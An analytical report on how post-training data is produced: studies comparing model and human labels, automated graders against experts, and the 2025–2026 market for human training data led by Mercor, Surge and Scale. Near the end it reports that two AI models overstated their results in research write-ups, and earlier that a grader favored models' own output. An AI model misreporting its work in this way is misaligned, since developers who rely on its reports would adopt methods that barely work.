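| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
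| Answer judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The first two differences were not statistically significant, and raters who saw the two trained models' answers side by side had no clear preference. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length lowered their win rates to about the same level, 61% and 59%. The difference in harmlessness was significant, but raters only marked each answer as harmful or harmless, so an evasive answer would have counted as harmless.

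PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs. Earlier research found 73% to 77% agreement between people on the same dataset. The comparison favors the model, though, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was confident. Its highest agreement with human choices was 69% for helpful answers and 72% for harmless ones.

Agreement with human labels also imperfectly predicted how much people liked the final chat models. Reward models trained on PaLM 2 L's labels were 2 to 8 percentage points worse at predicting human choices on new pairs than those trained on human labels, but people liked the resulting chat models just as much.

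Even a weak labeler was useful. PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model, agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summaries. When the team swapped the order of the answers in each pair, it chose the same position again 56% of the time. People still preferred summaries from a model trained on its labels to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another test, the starting model scored answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Raters preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time, so this was a case of self-improvement.

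Combining both kinds of label did not help. Summaries from a model trained on both human and model labels beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone. The difference could be due to chance.

### Replacing most written examples, but not all

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced whole training examples, not just their labels. They used four datasets for judging whether a text supports a claim and four for answering questions about a passage. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given each passage and a few human examples, and wrote a new claim with its label or a new question with its answer. Ashok and May fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of constant size, gradually replacing the human examples with synthetic ones.

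On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused a large drop. In sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably gave better results than using only synthetic data. The pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

This seems to conflict with ReST-EM, where a model's solutions were better training data than human ones. But ReST-EM kept only solutions that matched an answer key, while Ashok and May trained on examples with no such check. Their tests may also have favored human data. People wrote the test questions, so a few human examples could have taught the model their style. Ashok and May scored the question-answering tasks with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human answer, and the synthetic answers tended to be longer.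 Style is probably not the whole explanation, because human data also helped when they trained on some claim-checking datasets and tested on another.

### Nemotron-4 340B: 20,000 human examples and ratings

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a full chat model that NVIDIA built with a similar division of labor. Models generated over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and human annotators supplied about 20,000 items. Half of those items were fine-tuning examples, and the other half were human preference data, in a dataset called HelpSteer2.

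HelpSteer2 had the greater influence. NVIDIA trained a reward model on it to predict ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model then filtered synthetic conversations and ranked most of the synthetic answer pairs for prompts without a checkable answer. The two types of preference training used sets of 160,000 and 300,000 pairs, so 10,000 human items shaped far more judgments. Any consistent mistake in those items could have affected as many.

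NVIDIA had first used a prompted language model to rank the pairs. It switched to the reward model because that model was more accurate on a benchmark of hard-to-distinguish chat answers. The reward model chose correctly 87% of the time, GPT-4o 70%, and the prompted model 54%, little better than guessing.

Trained annotators compared the finished Nemotron model with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts. Nemotron won 28% of the comparisons, tied 47% and lost 25%, so a competitive chat model could be built with few new human labels. NVIDIA did not train a second version with more human data, so the effect of adding more labels is unknown. The 98% figure does not count older human work, such as the real users' conversations that supplied many of the prompts and the answers that came with the GSM8K and MATH problems.

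### Skywork-Reward-V2: people with tools, models with examples

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and model labels more closely to train reward models. They collected 40 million answer pairs, mostly from public datasets, and cleaned them in repeated rounds:

1. Human annotators verified a small set of comparisons.
2. The team trained a reward model, found the verified comparisons it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs among the unverified ones.
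3. Several language models labeled those pairs, with similar human-verified comparisons in the prompt as examples.

After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. Models then checked the remaining millions of pairs without further human work, and the final training set contained 26 million.

The team compared types of labels in the first round by average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the models human-verified examples added another 0.9 points. Human filtering raised the starting score by 2.3 points.

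A second experiment shows how much "human labels" can vary. Annotators worked under three sets of conditions, and the gains are relative to a starting score of 71.0:

| What annotators had | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | +0.4 |
| Also written guidance on what to look for in that pair | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and language models | +3.2 |

The first gain may not be real, since the three batches of data had already differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check. Annotators who simply read two answers and picked one did barely better than the models. Most of the benefit came from model-drafted guidance and from tools that included other models, although the annotators had to make the final decision.

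The language models apparently labeled without search engines or code execution, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model with the same tools would do. Liu and colleagues also couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time as labelers, and they leave open whether such models could do the work alone.

### Automated graders and professional experts

The pairs in these studies were mostly short texts. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated grader on professional work. Experts from 44 occupations designed tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a revenue forecast or a legal document. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

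A verdict counted as 1 if it favored the model's work, 0.5 if it was a tie and 0 if it favored the human's. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the absolute difference between them. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, averaged 65.7% agreement with experts, who averaged 70.8% with one another. Picking a winner by coin toss would average 50%, so the grader's agreement above chance was about three quarters of the experts'.

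The grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' preference for their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks in the public set because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for example when a task required finding music online. They still recommend human experts for grading.

Researchers have made similar comparisons in other fields. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written grading criteria (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model, as a grader for HealthBench. *SoK* (2026) reviews grading in law, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers business cases.

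| Task | Measure | Model with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in 44 occupations | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Health conversations | F1 (accuracy, with equal weight for "met" and "not met") | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Chinese legal practice | Correlation | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| US legal research | Kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Business cases | Scores within ten points of each other | 40% | 46.7% |

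The graders come close to the experts' level and sometimes exceed it. The result for US legal research is partly due to the method, because the grader had to match the majority verdict of three attorneys, which varies less than one attorney's opinion.

Experts had often already done much of the work by writing the criteria. The review of legal grading reports some much worse results for model judges given only general criteria. On summaries of Swiss court decisions, a judge given a reference text and generic categories produced scores that correlated at only 0.26 with expert ratings. A simple measure of word overlap did equally well.

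The HealthBench figures also cover only part of the benchmark because, as *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) explains, physicians checked the grading of 34 criteria shared across many conversations, but not the thousands that were each written for a single conversation. Two graders that agree with physicians about equally often can also produce different scores. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original grader, scored about 0.71 for agreement with physicians, close to Gemma's 0.698. Yet Gemma gave one model 6.4 points less than GPT-4.1 did on the shared criteria, and higher scores than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark.

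When experts often disagree with each other, an automated grader can more easily match the experts' level of agreement. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements. The automated grader's scores correlated strongly with the experts' combined judgment, though 20 statements is a very small sample.

For training, it also matters whether the errors share a pattern. Suppose that each expert gives the correct verdict 80% of the time and that their errors are unrelated. Two experts then agree 68% of the time, and a model that agrees with them equally often is also right 80% of the time. But when many experts share the labeling, their errors partly cancel out, while a single model labeling everything may make the same error thousands of times, such as preferring longer answers. Wilson and colleagues found such patterned errors far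 more harmful to training than random ones.

### What $10,000 buys

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of labeling one pair of summaries in September 2023. A person cost $0.67 at the rates of Google's annotation service, and a model cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices. With a budget of $10,000, a developer could have bought:

| Plan | Human comparisons | Model comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 14,925 | 0 |
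| Model only | 0 | 166,667 |
| $4,000 for people, $6,000 for the model | 5,970 | 100,000 |

The second plan looks best for Reddit summaries, where model labels worked as well as the same number of human labels. Mixing human and model labels makes sense only if the human labels do something that the model labels cannot.

Having people recheck a random sample of the model's labels would achieve little. If the model disagrees with people on 22% of the 100,000 pairs, rechecking 5,970 would change about 1,300 labels and reduce the disagreement to 20.7%. Even if the developer could target the checks so that half of them found a disagreement, the rate would fall only to 19%. The human labels would probably be more useful for training a reward model, as at NVIDIA, or as examples for model judges, as in Skywork-Reward-V2.

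Written examples require a different calculation. Ashok and May fitted a curve to the scores of models trained on n synthetic examples:

score = a₀ + a₁ log n.

They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to estimate how many synthetic ones would have produced the same gain. On this kind of curve, each doubling of the data adds the same amount, so even a small gain can require a very large number of examples. Dividing the median estimate by 200 gives a break-even price:

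| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones | A human example is the better buy if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA (questions about stories) | 36,901 | 185 synthetic examples |
| WANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 6,006 | 30 |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 237 | 1.2 |

(The paper reverses the price ratio for WANLI, as if the synthetic example cost more.) At the 2023 prices, a human label cost about 11 times as much as a model's. If the same ratio applied to written examples, human-written ones would be better value for three of the four datasets. At Lambert's more recent prices, the ratio is above 100, and human-written examples could still be better value only for FairyTaleQA. These figures are rough because writing an example takes more work than comparing two answers. Ashok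 and May also advise against taking the largest estimates literally.

The price of a model's label also excludes the human work that went into training the model. Most labeling models learned to follow instructions and judge answers partly from human examples or comparisons. A developer who pays six cents for a label is reusing that work, so these experiments don't show that models could have learned to judge without it.

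### What average scores can miss

Some studies use models to evaluate the result as well as to label the data. *ALMA* (2024) describes training a base version of Llama 3 with fewer than 10,000 human-labeled examples, under 1% of the usual amount. After 11 rounds, the trained model came close to Meta's chat version on five benchmarks. But the scores came from GPT-4o and a reward model, which may share the preferences of the models that produced the training data. Meta's reward models had similarly overstated Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT. The human evaluations by Lee and colleagues and by NVIDIA are therefore stronger evidence, although both used everyday requests that ordinary annotators could judge.

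Human checks can also miss failures in a narrow subject. The 5,970 human labels in the mixed plan would measure a judge's overall agreement with people to within about one percentage point. If questions about drug interactions made up 1% of the data, only about 60 labels would cover them, and the margin of error for agreement on those questions would be about 11 points. A judge could agree with people on 78% of other questions but only 50% of those on drug interactions, and its overall agreement would fall by just 0.3 points. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so its average is weak evidence of how well the grader assesses nurses' work, for example.

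Finding such failures requires a larger sample from each specialist subject and labelers qualified in that subject. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts' judgments as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased model label could do serious harm.

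## The market for human training data in 2025 and 2026

Companies that sell human-produced training data to AI developers grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026, even though models were writing and grading more training data themselves. The best known, Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, recruit contractors and assign them tasks.

### What AI companies spend

Mercor, founded in 2023, had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

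These gross figures include what Mercor pays its contractors. That share is about two thirds, according to a Chinese summary of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, and would be about $410 million for the six months. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, which is close to the company's figure. If the same 30,000 people work throughout a week, they earn an average of about $930 each, or roughly 20 hours' pay at $45 an hour.

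Growth continued after June. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

Figures for the other two companies are less complete. Surge took in over $1 billion in 2024, according to OODAloop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*. Moreau's (2026) *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Scale had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion for 2025. Then Meta bought nearly half of the company, and several customers that compete with Meta paused their work with Scale. Faisal's (2026) *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* reports that Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce about a month later.

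| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | over $1 billion | $1.4 billion | not known |
| Scale AI | about $870 million | not known | target of more than $1 billion |
| Mercor | not known | about $360 million | $614 million in the first half |

Some of Mercor's growth may therefore be business that Scale lost, and not new demand.

The market has also moved away from generalist work. Surge grew by offering highly skilled contractors, while older firms had relied on large pools of low-wage labor, according to Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (2025). Faisal sees Scale's latest job cuts, in December 2026, as part of the same shift from high-volume labeling to specialized evaluation. But dozens of the people who lost their jobs were on the team that works with leading AI developers, so specialized work isn't safe either. Scale says it is still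 investing in that business.

### Writing the tests instead of the answers

Meta bought mostly written answers and comparisons for its Llama models. Chatbots trained on human ratings learned to sound intelligent but were often too unreliable for practical work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Programming was an exception because developers could test code automatically, but there is no equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars to have professionals write down in detail what good work looks like.

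One of these workers, identified by the pseudonym Katya, had lost much of her content marketing work to AI. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a rubric listing what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Other contractors review the rubrics, grade a model's answers against them, or write out how they reached an ideal answer in the style of a model's chain of thought.

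Some customers want rubrics only for tasks that their model can't yet do, so contractors also have to write "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. These are hard to write because models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve advanced physics problems but tell a traveler to change between two rail lines that don't connect.

Rubrics are useful for such tasks because they give partial credit. Suppose a model writes four answers to one of them, and the answers meet 3, 4, 6 and 7 of ten criteria. If only a perfect answer passes, all four fail, so rejection sampling keeps nothing and GRPO gets no training signal. With scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, GRPO gives the answers weights of −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26, so training can favor the better attempts before any of them meets all ten criteria.

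A rubric also spreads the cost of an expert's time over many answers. Eight hours of work at $45 an hour costs $360, whether the expert writes one ideal answer or a rubric. The ideal answer gives the developer one training example. If a model judge uses the rubric to score 1,600 answers, the expert's time costs about 23 cents per answer, a third of what Google paid for a single human comparison of two summaries in 2023. But a badly chosen criterion will distort all 1,600 scores.

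People still read and rate answers too. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations as part of Project Lily. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that they check, among other things, whether the answers are too sycophantic.

### Building places for models to practice

Agents train in what developers call an environment, a simulated workplace with software, files and tasks, plus a way to score the outcome.

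Mercor employs lawyers, teachers, bankers, consultants and other professionals to create the contents of simulated organizations, which it calls "world-building". Each team plays the staff of one organization, with its own email accounts, calendar and chat, and produces a hundred or more files about a business question, such as whether a mining company should start building data centers. One worker remembered doing this for 16 hours a day, several days in a row. A second team takes over the files and looks for tasks that a model fails when working inside the simulated organization, then writes ideal answers and rubrics for them. One team was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", so the workers guessed that hundreds or even thousands of people were involved.

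Agents also need simulated software to practice in. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup Mercor's chief executive had backed, in July 2026. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

A program can score some of these tasks. If an agent has to enter an invoice, for example, a program can check the simulated accounts for the right amount under the right supplier. Some researchers therefore expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas, according to 茄子's summary. But a program can't tell whether the mining company's plan is wise, so the developer still needs an expert's rubric for that. Mercor maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields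 such as law.

### Pay and insecurity

Pay can be good. One job advertisement offered $45 an hour or more, and some specialists earn $150 or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). But the work is precarious, even for the most qualified.

Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the client had canceled it. She had been counting on the money for a rental deposit. On a later project, tasks were so scarce that everyone rushed to claim them whenever a message appeared. Another project was nearly identical to her first, except that she also had to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Almost every worker interviewed for 凤凰网's article said that as a Mercor project went on, requirements grew, time limits shrank and pay fell. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up and brought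 in new recruits.

Mercor has contractors install software called Insightful, which records their working time to the second and can lead to deductions for time it classes as unproductive. A television writer was so afraid of exceeding the time limits that he switched the timer off and worked unpaid while he read instructions, and then whenever a task ran over. Contractors usually don't know which company they are working for or how it will use their work, so they are unlikely to notice when a rubric doesn't suit its purpose.

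These accounts come mainly from people who agreed to talk to a journalist, and contented workers may have had less reason to do so. But the deadlines still matter for the data. A retail specialist who wrote stumpers about inventory software had her time limit for each task cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

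### When the human label comes from a model

Data companies forbid contractors from using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox it immediately removes anyone it catches using AI.

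Contractors who use AI are hard to catch. Other contractors review their work, and the reviewers' instructions forbid detection software, because it is unreliable, and any use of AI, even for translation or grammar. Reviewers look for repeated words, typical punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell the people they review which signs they found. These checks probably catch careless users more often than people who, like the retail specialist, have a second chatbot disguise the text. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much supposedly human data comes from models.

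Model collapse seems unlikely to be the main problem here, because AI-assisted contractors contribute only part of a dataset, and reviewers have checked it. Both Cox and 凤凰网's article do mention model collapse as a danger.

Losing independent human judgment is a more serious problem. Suppose a model judge agrees with people on 78% of comparisons, and a developer collects human labels to test it. If a fifth of the contractors secretly copy the judge's verdicts, their labels match every time and measured agreement rises to 82.4%. The judge then looks like a better substitute for people than it is. Contractors who use a different model would raise the figure less, but their labels might still share some of the judge's errors.

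Errors from annotators who all rely on the same chatbot could do more damage in training than sabotage. Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. If a tenth of annotators reversed every choice, they would cancel out the honest choices of another tenth and weaken the overall signal by a fifth, but the signal would still favor the better answers. Annotators who share a chatbot would instead skew the data toward its preferences, because their errors follow the same pattern and don't cancel out.

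Annotators can work better with AI. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced more useful labels with language models, but they used the models openly and made the final decision themselves. When contractors hide their use of AI, a customer can't tell whether a person checked the answer or just pasted it in.

The harm also depends on the task. If a chatbot helps write a stumper, the developer can still test whether the target model fails. But the model can appear to fail because the question is ambiguous or the ideal answer is wrong, and a contractor who let a chatbot write all three parts may not notice.

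### Is human data the main cost of progress?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that high-quality human data is the main marginal cost of training leading models and will hold back progress if current trends continue. They compared the estimated combined 2024 revenue of major labeling companies, including Scale, Surge and Mercor, with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. By this estimate, labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing.

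This ratio compares labeling revenue from all of these companies' customers with the computing cost of only the final training runs of a few models. As Zhu and Kang acknowledge, that cost leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments and the construction of data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $6 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion to run models for users. That leaves about $4.2 billion for research and training, roughly twice the combined revenue of Surge and Scale. Human data may cost more than a final training run but much less than developing a model.

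Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can hardly describe the whole market. Surge and Scale together took in about $2 billion in 2024, so all labeling companies combined would have had to earn under $25 million the year before. The figure is probably weighted heavily toward Mercor, which started from almost nothing. Zhu and Kang attribute the growth largely to Mercor and don't expect it to continue at that rate.

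Their two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 for each training example:

| Model | Examples | Assumed cost of the data | Cost of computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 (reasoning) | about 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL (database queries) | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

At $100 each, the 800,000 or so fine-tuning examples for DeepSeek-R1 would cost $80 million, whereas the computing time to create them cost about a cent per example. Even at $10 each, the data would cost more than the computing. But these prices assume that developers commission every example from a person, which they often don't do.

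For new professional tasks, however, $100 may be too low. A rubric and ideal answer that take three and a half hours to write cost more than $150 at $45 an hour, before Mercor's share. Zhu and Kang's estimate is most plausible for this kind of work, where no contest or textbook has already supplied the problem and the answer.

### Will the demand last?

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He points out that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, and that an agent needs to know both how people generally do a job and how a particular company wants it done. On this view, experts will keep finding new work writing tests and building environments as models master old tasks.

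Foody made this argument while announcing a $750 million investment that valued Mercor at $20 billion, so he had reason to predict growth. But Mercor has told investors it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with about 67 cents now. Mercor also expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with more coming from startups and large businesses that want to test and train their own agents. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes a plan for an Asian office meant to attract Chinese model developers, among others.

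In July 2025, Reuters found investors divided on data labeling. Some saw a lasting need for it, while others worried that low margins and dependence on human labor would leave the industry open to automation. OpenAI had at one point expected its spending on acquiring training data to fall from about $500 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That budget may include licenses for existing text as well as new human work.

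Mercor's revenue has grown several times over since the investors voiced those worries, so demand has not fallen yet. But revenue would also grow fast if developers were racing to buy whatever data their models still lacked. A question written to stump a model loses most of its value once the model can answer it. Individual kinds of work can therefore disappear quickly while total spending rises, as long as experts keep finding things that models get wrong.

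### Why revenue is a poor measure of human work

A developer that replaces a generalist at $20 an hour with a lawyer at $100 pays five times as much for the same hours. Part of the growth in revenue since 2024 must reflect this change in who does the work. Revenue also omits unpaid time, like the television writer's, and to that extent understates the amount of work done.

Data vendors' revenue also excludes labeling done inside AI companies. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, June 2026) described engineers in a 6,500-person unit who were angry that Meta had drafted them to label data. Their work doesn't appear in any vendor's accounts, although an hour of it probably costs Meta more than an hour of a contractor's.

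Developers may buy human data because their rivals do, or because they can't tell in advance which data will help, so high spending doesn't prove that the data was necessary. NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated items for its Nemotron chat model. Some of the most useful human data also costs very little in the long run. Surge helped OpenAI produce GSM8K, the set of math problems used in STaR and many later experiments, and researchers have trained models on it for years without paying anyone to write the problems again.

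To find out how much human data a model needs, developers would have to train it with different amounts and compare the results, as Ashok and May did on a small scale. The companies that spend the most on experts have not published such a comparison.

### The engineers who run post-training

Post-training also requires engineers, who choose the prompts, set up the filters, start the training runs and work out why a score has dropped. Models have begun to do parts of this work too.

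In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would buy 16 hours of an expert contractor's time at $150 an hour. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they think an agent can manage, so the 46% doesn't mean that agents could do nearly half of all the work.

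Inventing a better way to train a model has proved much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a developer who relied on those write-ups would have adopted a method that barely worked.
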